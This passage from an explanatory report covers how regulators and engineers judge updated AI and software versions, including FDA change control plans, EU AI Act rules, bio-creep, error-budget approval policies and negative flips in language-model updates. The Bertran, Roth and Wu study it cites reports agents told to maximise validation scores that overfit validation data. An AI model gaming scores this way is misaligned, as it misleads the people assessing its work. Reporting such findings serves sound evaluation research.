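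The margin had limited importance in this case. Version 2 would have passed even with a margin of 2 points. It also had to meet the original device's minimum standards, which required a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. If the maker applied these tests to the full cohort at the usual 5% level, version 2 had to find at least 33 of the 83 IPF cases, one fewer than version 1 found. The fixed minimum was therefore much stricter than the margin. But for a device that performs far above its minimum standards, the margin would be the main protection against a worse version.

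IMVARIA employs several of the paper's authors. The software's full design is proprietary, and results for individual patients are available only on request. Makers usually run the tests for ordinary submissions too, but FDA's reviewers see those results before the new version goes on sale. Under a plan, the reviewers approve the method beforehand and the maker decides whether the results pass. The paper also promises "better diagnostic assessments for patients", although it reports that the paired comparisons were not statistically significant. Independent researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty by running both versions on patients whom IMVARIA has never seen.

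New patients would also help because the cohort's data date from 2005 to 2018. Testing both versions on the same old cases takes little effort and makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether either version still works well with today's scanners and patients. As with the runway detector's test images, the cohort will also become less useful if IMVARIA keeps using it to choose between versions.

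### Few devices have a plan

Predetermined change control plans are still rare. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found that 43 of the 794 devices it identified (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

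They also checked what information about each plan was public, and found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four elements were public for 72%, or about 31 plans. For the other plans, the confidential version that FDA reviewed may well contain the missing elements, but a hospital considering the device would not know.

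*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed FDA data up to April 2026 and found that none of the public summaries for 34 radiology devices with these plans described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. FDA asks makers to consider both in its guidance. Without them, a plan sets out how to update a device but does little to help the maker notice that the device needs updating.

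Dabek and colleagues do not know why so few makers use plans, and refer to "unidentified barriers". Lack of experience is probably not the main reason, because they found the process generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience. Timing probably explains some of the low use, because FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, about two-thirds of the way through the study period. Of the 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 received clearance in 2025.

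Other makers may have no use for a plan. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, makers generally lock their models after authorisation. A maker that doesn't expect to retrain gains nothing from a plan, and minor changes never needed a new submission even without one. A maker that does expect to retrain has to design and defend tests for a change it may never make, when it mainly wants its first version approved. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that the flexibility makers get in practice depends on what the regulator will accept. These explanations are plausible, but finding out which matters most would require interviews with makers.

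### "Pre-determined" changes in EU law

The EU AI Act also has a form of advance approval. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

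It isn't clear how precisely a provider has to describe these changes. Take the face-recognition system that keeps learning so that it can identify new employees. Its provider might write any of the following:

- The system will add the faces of new employees to those it recognises.
- The system will keep learning, but its error rate will stay below 1% for every ethnic group, and the provider will check this monthly.
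- The system will learn from the faces it processes.

If the first kind of description is necessary, the exception hardly covers learning, because the provider can't foresee how adding new faces will affect the recognition of others. If the third is enough, almost anything the system later becomes would count as planned. The second is probably the most sensible reading. Like a PCCP, it sets limits on the result and a way of checking them, but the Act doesn't say who should choose the 1%.

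Who accepts the description of planned changes also matters. FDA at least reviews a plan before the maker can use it, but for many high-risk systems outside medicine, including those used in hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider would then plan the changes, judge its own plan and later decide whether it had kept to it.

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, found that by early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on AI agents or on systems whose behaviour changes while they run. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace how its behaviour drifts. Article 3(23) covers only changes to the AI system itself, so changes in the world around it do not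 require a new assessment. Only the Act's separate duty to monitor systems after release can protect against those changes.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which can likewise require a new conformity assessment after a significant change. According to Freyer and colleagues, the resulting paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell devices with fixed models. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the regulation. The maker would submit the plan with its application, and changes within the plan would not need a new authorisation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree, and Freyer and colleagues expect them to do so in 2027 or 2028.

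The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act adopted in July 2026, has postponed the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices until August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit those duties where medical device law gives equivalent protection.

Freyer and colleagues, whose affiliations include the device maker Philips, welcome the PCCP proposal but consider it incomplete. They point out that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. The proposal doesn't deal with models that learn continuously from new data, or with agents that search databases whose contents change. They ask EU authorities to specify what evidence and monitoring a maker needs when it changes software outside an agreed plan, and what should trigger a reassessment.

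### Planning for a model that doesn't exist yet

The main objection to approving changes in advance is that it works only for changes that someone can foresee. A company that builds medical software on a rented general-purpose language model knows that the model's provider will release another version, but not what data the provider will use to train it or how it will behave. The company therefore can't write the specific description of modifications that FDA wants. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) also warns that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

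Medical regulators offer little experience with generative AI to learn from. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI by June 2026. In March it had given "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, but that status falls well short of authorisation.

The objection is weaker for narrow uses, because a maker can sometimes specify the tests without being able to specify the change. Suppose a program uses a language model to extract the list of medicines from a hospital discharge letter. Pharmacists could prepare the correct lists for 3,000 letters, and the plan could require any new model to omit no more medicines than the original did, to invent none, and to do equally well on handwritten letters and rare drugs. The maker doesn't need to know how the next model works to run this test. IMVARIA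 likewise added a whole new network, and the comparison of results did not depend on understanding its weights. The plan would have to describe the change as "replacement of the language model with any version that meets these conditions", and FDA would have to accept a description that broad.

Writing such a plan is much harder for a chatbot that advises patients, because the writers have to guess which questions patients will ask and which mistakes a future model might make. The next version may answer all the test questions better and yet be more willing to suggest a dose, or more easily persuaded by a patient who insists on a wrong diagnosis. It will still pass if nobody thought to test for these changes. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the retrained model unexpectedly learned to predict instability, and the maker needed a new submission because it wanted to advertise this ability.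 Patients can start using a chatbot's new ability on the day of the update, whether or not the maker advertises it.

The maker must also be able to test the new version before patients use it, which is hard if the maker rents a model that the provider can change without notice. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) warn that the company building on the model may have no way under its contract to get the documentation it needs, and they recommend making that documentation a condition of purchase.

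A contract could also require the provider to give notice of new versions and keep the old one running until the medical company has finished its tests. The company could then treat the change as a planned update. This would only be a temporary solution, because providers eventually retire old models. If the replacement fails the tests in the plan and the old version is about to be retired, the company can no longer follow the protocol by keeping the device as it was. It would have to find another model that passes or withdraw the product.

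## What do trial statistics say about a long series of small changes?

Plans for updating a medical device often let each new version be slightly worse than the current one. IMVARIA's plan for Fibresolve, for example, allowed a 10-point margin. One small loss may not matter much, but a maker that updates its software every month could accumulate dozens. Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where a new drug can win approval by being almost as good as an existing one, and the next drug can win approval by being almost as good as the new one.

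### Showing that something is no worse

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers accept that a new drug may be slightly less effective because it has some other advantage, such as a lower price or fewer side effects. They start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least the margin ε, and try to refute it. If D is the true difference in performance (new minus old), they test

H₀: D ≤ −ε against H₁: D > −ε.

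As in the Fibresolve test, the whole confidence interval for D must lie above −ε. A small trial gives a wide interval, so a maker that collects too little evidence will usually fail the test.

A software team might instead follow a "no detected harm" rule and release an update unless a test detects a significant loss. Under this rule, a less precise test is more likely to let a harmful update through. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update is 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The team would release the update 56% of the time under this rule, compared with 0.08% under the non-inferiority rule. The gap can widen when a team checks many groups of users. In a simulation with 32 groups, one of which had lost slightly more than the margin, the "no detected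 harm" rule led to release in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%.

Non-inferiority trials can lack what *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) calls assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. A trial without it will probably show no difference between the drugs, which counts as success in a non-inferiority trial. A set of test questions that every version of an AI system answers correctly has the same flaw.

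### Ten versions, each 2 points worse

Suppose a diagnostic model starts with a sensitivity of 90%, the margin is 5 points, and each of ten new versions is truly 2 points worse than the last. For each comparison, the maker runs both versions on 2,000 new patients who have the disease and calculates a 95% interval. Each version finds 3% of patients whom its predecessor missed and misses 5% whom its predecessor found. (Against the original, the first figure stays at 3% and the second grows by 2 points per version.) The approximate chances of passing are:

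| Version | True sensitivity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 99.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 84% | 99.7% | 0.05% |
| 4 to 10 | 82% down to 70% | 99.7% each | Almost zero |

If the maker compares each version with the previous one, there is a 97% chance that all ten pass. The tenth misses 30% of patients, three times as many as the original, even though every test result was correct. This is called bio-creep. Larger tests make it more likely, because a 2-point loss really is within the margin and more data only confirms that. With only 1,000 patients per test, each version would have a 92% chance of passing, and the chance that all ten pass would be 43%.

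If the maker compares every version with the original, the model in use will almost certainly end up at 88% or 86%. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine trials, similarly argues that margins should rest partly on the older drug's original placebo-controlled trials. But a fixed reference does not protect later improvements. If the model had first risen to 96%, a version at 86% would still have a 30% chance of passing against the original.

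### Spending an error budget

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for a policy that prevents bio-creep without blocking improvement. In their setup, a maker proposes a new model at regular intervals, for any reason and by any method. The policy compares the new model with earlier ones on patient data collected after the proposal. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure, such as sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one. Each approval decision tests the null hypothesis that the update is unacceptable, so a series of updates leads to a sequence of hypothesis tests.

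Two kinds of error can accumulate. One is bio-creep. The other comes from testing many times, since even a test that wrongly approves only 5% of bad updates will probably approve at least one if it sees 20 of them. The first of the paper's two error rates covers both:

Bad approval count (BAC) = the expected number of bad approvals in the last W periods.

An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier, and not only the latest.

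To keep this count below a limit of, say, 0.2, the policy gives each proposed model a share of that limit. The share caps the probability of wrongly approving the model, and the shares inside the window may not add up to more than 0.2. With a window of 15 periods and one proposal per period, an equal share is a little over 0.01. When a test drops out of the window, its share can be used again. With an infinite window, no share could be reused, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

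The policy compares each proposal with the oldest approved model first and moves on to the next-oldest only if the proposal passes. Because it stops at the first failure, every comparison can use the proposal's full share. If the evidence is inconclusive, the proposal can wait a few periods for data from more patients, with its share spread over the repeated comparisons.

The second error rate, bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR), suits makers and regulators who would accept an occasional bad update in exchange for faster progress. A benchmark is an approved model that the policy has also found to be better than the previous benchmark. Within the window,

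bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks),

bad benchmark ratio = benchmarks that were not really better / (1 + new benchmarks).

One bad approval alongside three new benchmarks gives a bad approval ratio of 0.25. The policy controls the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator, rather than the ratio itself. Each new benchmark enlarges the budget, so a maker gets more chances by making real improvements. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit, because a maker could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

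Feng and colleagues compared these policies with simpler ones in simulations with a margin of 5 points. The first two columns of results show sensitivity at the end of the simulation, and the third shows its average over the whole simulation.

| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Maker retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
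| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the last approved | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Control BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Control BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the measures swapping roles each time. Although every proposal improved one measure, comparing it with the last approved model let both fall by about 7 points overall. Comparing proposals with the original model did badly in the second simulation, where the model had improvements to lose. Only the two policies with error budgets did reasonably well in both simulations.

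These policies delay good updates. In the third simulation, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but average sensitivity along the way was almost 10 points lower under an error budget than under automatic approval. In medicine, that means more missed diagnoses before a better model is approved. The paper's conclusion that these policies control bio-creep without substantially reducing the approval of good updates therefore looks optimistic.

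These guarantees also assume a stable patient population. When the ranking of the models changed over time, average sensitivity was 68.7% under the BAC policy, compared with 71.2% without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a policy that adjusts how readily it approves updates as conditions change, and can make the software decline to give a prediction. This policy limits average error even when the population shifts, provided the shifts are not too large and correct diagnoses keep arriving.

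### One test set, many versions

These policies test each proposal on new patients. Reusing one test set is much cheaper but creates a second problem. Suppose a developer makes random changes that have no real benefit. Some will score slightly higher on the test set by luck, and if the developer keeps those and builds on them, the score rises while true performance stays the same or falls. This can happen even if the developer never sees the test cases, because each score gives a little information about them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit this effect by controlling how much information about the test set the developer receives.

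Reusing test data can let bad changes through even when the developer learns only whether each change passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each had passed an ordinary test at the 10% level. At least one bad change passed in 75% of the simulations. The tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, when the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

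The safest remedy is to test every version on fresh data. Suppose a maker plans ten tests and wants at most a 5% chance of ever approving a bad update. Each test must then use a 0.5% threshold, and it needs about 1.9 times as many cases as a test at 5% to have the same chance of detecting a good update. Ten fresh test sets therefore need about 19 times as many cases in total as a single test at 5%.

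The maker can instead reuse one test set, return only "approved" or "not approved", and adjust the threshold. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead the developer along many paths, but those paths contain at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different tests in total. Dividing 5% by 1,023 gives a threshold of about 0.005%. One test set 3.6 times the ordinary size is enough for this threshold, because the number of cases needed grows much more slowly than the threshold shrinks.

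Reusing a test set therefore needs far fewer labelled cases, but the developer no longer finds out why a version failed. The test set also becomes outdated, like IMVARIA's old scans.

Dividing the threshold equally also makes each test stricter than necessary, because most versions resemble one another. Feng, Pennello and colleagues reassign an approved update's share of the threshold to later tests and account for the similarity between versions. In a simulation with 15 proposed updates, most of them beneficial, their best method approved 5.5 on average, compared with two under equal division.

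In practice, reusing validation data often does less harm than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude-based agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents that learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, validation results were more than 10% better than results on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. An assessor can't assume that a developer under pressure will behave like the first group.

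### Updates to language-model agents

Developers now let language models propose software changes in rapid succession, including changes to the prompts, memory and tools of the agents that run on those models. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), agents revised themselves over 30 rounds on tests of question answering and programming. When the agents kept every change that raised the score, an average of 45.6% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. With an error budget and a non-inferiority test, the figure was 2.8%. A stricter method, from *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), limits the chance of even one false acceptance. One version accepted no changes, and another accepted three across all the runs.

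The 2.8% result is much better than what the method guarantees, which is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will lose 10 points or more. The method limits bad approvals but doesn't rule out bio-creep, because it compares each version with the one before. Five changes that each lost 9 points would add up to a 45-point loss without breaking the guarantee. Gao and colleagues include these tolerated losses in their formula for the final gain.

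Bad approvals don't always leave the final system worse, either. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a forest-cover classifier in each of 200 rounds. Always accepting the change that scored highest on 2,000 reused cases led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs, about a fifth of the changes accepted. A method that adjusted for every possible history of decisions accepted no false improvements. Yet the final classifiers had improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 and 7.02 points. A developer who cares only about the final version might reasonably choose the simpler rule, but an assessor who has to vouch for every version in use could not.

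In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) combine a fixed reference with fresh data. Their agents analyse drug studies and product experiments, for which the researchers can simulate unlimited data sets with known right conclusions. Few other uses of language models allow this. The budget for updates never runs out, because update number r receives a share proportional to 1/r²: 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 0.6% for the tenth. In 20 runs on drug studies, no approved agent exceeded the permitted rate of false positives (about 4.5%), while unchecked updates pushed the rate as high as 9.8%.

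### Where the assumptions fail

All these methods depend on agreement about what to measure, trustworthy reference answers, and enough labelled cases for each decision. A narrow diagnostic device can meet these conditions, though it may need a lot of labelled data. The simulation of steadily worsening proposals used about 239,000 labelled patients over 200 periods.

General-purpose models fail the first condition most clearly. The same model may write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions, and an update can improve one of these and harm another. An average score would hide the harm. A maker could require non-inferiority on every task it can list, though this would leave out tasks that users have yet to invent. Zhang and colleagues show that this requirement doesn't call for a stricter threshold on each task. But it makes good updates hard to approve. An update with an independent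 95% chance of passing each of 100 tasks would pass them all only 0.6% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on recognising digits, the tests were too small to approve any update, so the old model always stayed in place.

Trustworthy answers are scarce too. Experts can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but they may disagree about which of two essays is better, and their time is expensive. Many developers therefore use another language model as a judge. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a result that combining such judgements with human labels reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five judge updates it studied changed how severely the judge marked essays, and not always in the same direction. Someone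 who compares a model's March score with its October score may therefore be measuring a change in the judge. Having the same version of the judge mark both sets of answers would avoid this, if the old answers still exist.

The third condition fails for a related reason. Providers of popular models receive millions of new requests a day, but hardly any come with a verified answer. The shortage of verified answers is worse for a small company that rents the model, because it has to collect its own labelled cases each time the provider releases a new version.

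Even for medical devices, Feng, Emerson and Simon doubt that automatic approval can run indefinitely without holding back good updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

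## How much old evidence do software testers and reliability engineers carry over to a new version?

Software teams already combine occasional full reviews with quicker checks in between, much as Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest for medical devices. A team may change a program many times a day and can't examine all of it each time, so it keeps the tests from earlier work and reruns them after a change. This is called regression testing. If a test that used to pass now fails, the change has probably broken something. Developers add tests for new features and fixed bugs, so the collection grows and a full run can take hours. Testers therefore try to work out which old results still hold.

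### Choosing which tests to rerun

Testers usually trace what a change can affect, as aircraft makers do in change-impact analysis. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) defines a "safe" technique as one that finds every existing test whose execution the edit could affect. A simple version works like this:

1. When the tests first run, a tool records which functions each test executes.
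2. After an edit, the tool lists the functions that have changed.
3. The testers rerun every test that executed one of those functions and keep the old results for the rest.

A test that never runs the edited code follows the same steps as before, so it should give the same result if nothing else varies. If 600 of 20,000 tests run the edited code, the team can carry over the other 19,400 results. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing for robots, describes a similar method that maps which components depend on one another and traces those dependencies outward from the change.

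Selecting tests this way doesn't work for a retrained model, because nearly all the weights have changed and a safe technique would select every test. Rerunning them all is practical if the inputs are stored and a computer can mark the answers, but much less so if each test needs an expert's judgement or a flight.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of tests covering the main tasks and past failures. The team would run the whole set whenever the language model, the prompts or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. Because a language model rarely produces identical text twice, the tests check for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals.

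The tests should cover the whole application, not only the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose developers had to replace a hosted model, and found silent failures in 14 of 180 cases. One dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time because the program turned the retired model's error message into that answer.

### Right before, wrong now

A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. The runway detector's 100 new misses were negative flips, although its overall miss rate fell. Suppose that a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on 10,000 cases while 4% of all cases flip from right to wrong:

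| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The new version fixes 600 errors and introduces 400, so half of its 800 errors are new. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 800. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in different ways, so here it could be 4% of all cases or 4.4% of the cases that the old version got right.

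New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have learned to work around the old ones. If a program often misreads handwritten letters, pharmacists will check those letters, but they may miss new errors in typed ones, which earlier versions always read correctly.

### Flips in language models

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of fairly small open models, some released only three months apart. Across five updates and six sets of questions, between 2.6% and 55.2% of previously right answers became wrong. The highest figure came from a Mistral update that raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.8 points.

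Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each model, which makes some flips hard to interpret. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time may be right in one test and wrong in the next without having changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked two pairs of open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. A test with one answer per question missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

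Larger commercial models show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably worse if its share of right answers fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. They compared three pairs of models on three sets of questions. Average accuracy rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six, 4.4% to 8.3% of questions were reliably worse. They had chosen question sets on which the models were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong, so the rates may well be lower in routine work.

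They also drew one answer per question at random from each model, as an ordinary test would. Across the nine comparisons, 175 answers flipped from right to wrong, but only 87 of these flips were reliable losses. The single-answer test missed another 115 reliable losses. A company that wants to know whether a model has become less dependable at a particular task therefore has to repeat the test, which multiplies the cost.

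Some losses matter only to certain users. On a set of tasks with precise instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when Xu and Wu allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of Claude models, found similar failures. It also reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, but random variation could explain the different results just as well.

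### Training a model to flip less

Developers can reduce flips when they train the new model. In distillation, the new model learns both to answer correctly and to imitate the old model, sometimes only on cases that the old model got right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues set a limit on the flip rate and used distillation to approximate it. Developers can also average the outputs of several models, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but takes more computation to run. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), Schumann and colleagues reduced flips by interpolating between weights.

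Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that learn new categories. During training, they add a constant to the scores of the new categories, which forces the network to separate the old categories more clearly. They remove the constant before use. Combined with distillation from two models, this cut negative flips on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by a third, from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost no change in overall error. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 7.24%.

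A company that rents a model can't retrain it in this way, but it might keep the old version for risky requests. Sheng and Lu tried this by sending the old model the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to flip. In three trials, accuracy changed by only −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, because the old model also made errors that the new one had fixed. They chose the signals for picking these requests after seeing the results, so even the 1.8-point gain may be optimistic. Several of these signals also require access to the model's internal workings, which commercial providers rarely give.

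### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Regression tests show whether particular cases still work, but not how often a system will fail in use, because testers pick cases for their importance or difficulty. To estimate a failure rate, reliability engineers need trials that resemble real use.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, engineers commonly look for the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

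(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

After *n* trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

The count applies only to the version that ran the trials. A fleet of delivery robots that made 1,000 road crossings a day without a failure would need 30 days to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the maker installed new software every two weeks and restarted the count, each version would complete only 14,000 crossings, enough to support a claim of about 1 in 4,700. After a year, the fleet would have made 364,000 crossings without a failure across 26 versions, but the maker still couldn't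 claim 1 in 10,000 for any of them.

Adding up all the crossings would give a limit of about 1 in 121,000, but that limit applies to the average failure rate of the 26 versions. If 25 of them never failed and the latest failed once in 4,700 crossings, the average would still be 1 in 121,000. The maker therefore learns no more about the latest version from the total than from that version's own two weeks, unless it has some reason to think the versions are similar.

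### Credit for the old version's record

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such a reason is worth. A typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces the software that shuts down its reactor. The new system does the same job in the same plant, and engineers believe it is at least as good as the old one. The assessor expresses two beliefs as probabilities:

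P(p_old ≤ q) = 1 − α

P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

The first comes from the old system's record, and α is the remaining doubt about it. The second is the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. Many probability distributions fit these two statements. Littlewood and colleagues use the one that gives the new system the highest expected failure rate, so the assessor never claims more than the stated beliefs support.

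Take q = 0.001, α = 1% and c = 90%. The assessor can be at least 89% sure that both statements hold and that the new system therefore fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the remaining 11%, the worst possibility is a system that always fails. Before any trials, the expected failure rate could thus be as high as 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 ≈ 0.111. Clean trials of the new system reduce it:

| Clean trials of the new system | c = 90% | c = 99% | c = 100% |
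|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

Ten successful trials lower the expected failure rate a great deal, because a system that nearly always fails would not get through them. But the expected rate never falls below 0.001, however many more trials succeed. The assessor has said only that the old system's failure rate is no higher than 0.001 and that the new system's is no higher than the old one's, and both statements would be true if both rates were exactly 0.001.

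An assessor who can describe the old system's likely failure rate in more detail can get below that floor, but doubt about the new system then creates another. If c is 90%, the remaining 10% of doubt could, at worst, fall on exactly the possibilities in which the old system was most reliable. In an example where the old system's expected failure rate is 0.001, the new system's can't fall below about 0.0001. Raising c to 99% lowers this floor to about 0.00001.

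The old record only modestly reduces the number of trials needed when the required failure rate is very low. In one example with c = 100%, 100,000 clean trials support an expected failure rate of 0.000026. The simple formula, which ignores the old system, needs about 175,000 trials to support the same figure at 99% confidence. With c = 90%, an assessor who uses the old record needs 100,000 trials to claim 0.000114, compared with about 40,000 under the simple formula. The comparison is rough because one method gives an expected rate and the other an upper limit, but it suggests that the old record helps most when the new system has had few trials.

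Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. In the example with c = 100%, it would give an expected failure rate of about 0.000009 after 100,000 clean trials, a third of the cautious figure.

The main practical difficulty is finding a value for c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had estimated it. They suggest that a programmer who fixes a bug is more likely to improve a program than to make it worse, so c should exceed 50%. It could be much higher if the new system is the old one with an extra safety check. Retraining gives less reason for confidence than a bug fix or an added check, because it can introduce errors anywhere.

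A direct comparison of two models is probably a better source. In the runway example, the new version fixed 140 misses and introduced 100 new ones. If the test images represented real use, an assessor with no earlier opinion could be more than 99% confident that the new version misses fewer runways on average. But a value of c that is right for the average can still be wrong for particular conditions, such as wet runways at night.

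The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to conditions that seem no harder than before. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they believed the new conditions would be no harder, and Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996.

### Keeping part of the assurance

Engineers could carry over parts of the argument that a system is safe, instead of a failure rate. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this for learned components. Their group at the University of York had already developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). AMLAS covers a component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Repeating all of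 it after every retraining would be slow and expensive.

Their proposal has three stages. The developers first build the component and its safety case, then create monitors for the assumptions in that case. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. When a monitor raises an alarm, or when the developers want to improve the model, experts assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may decide to restrict how people use the system instead of changing the model. Otherwise, the developers retrain as little of the model as they can and repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS.

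Transfer learning makes this more plausible, because developers can freeze some layers of a network and retrain the others. They might then keep their evidence about the old data and the frozen layers, and check only the new data and the retrained layers. They would still have to repeat the final tests, because a frozen layer's output passes through retrained layers before it becomes an answer. Evidence that the old model gave safe answers therefore doesn't show that the new one will.

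Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn incrementally. They illustrate the process with examples but don't test it on a retrained model, so it isn't clear how much work it would save. Any savings would probably be mostly in requirements and data.

### Reusing a proof

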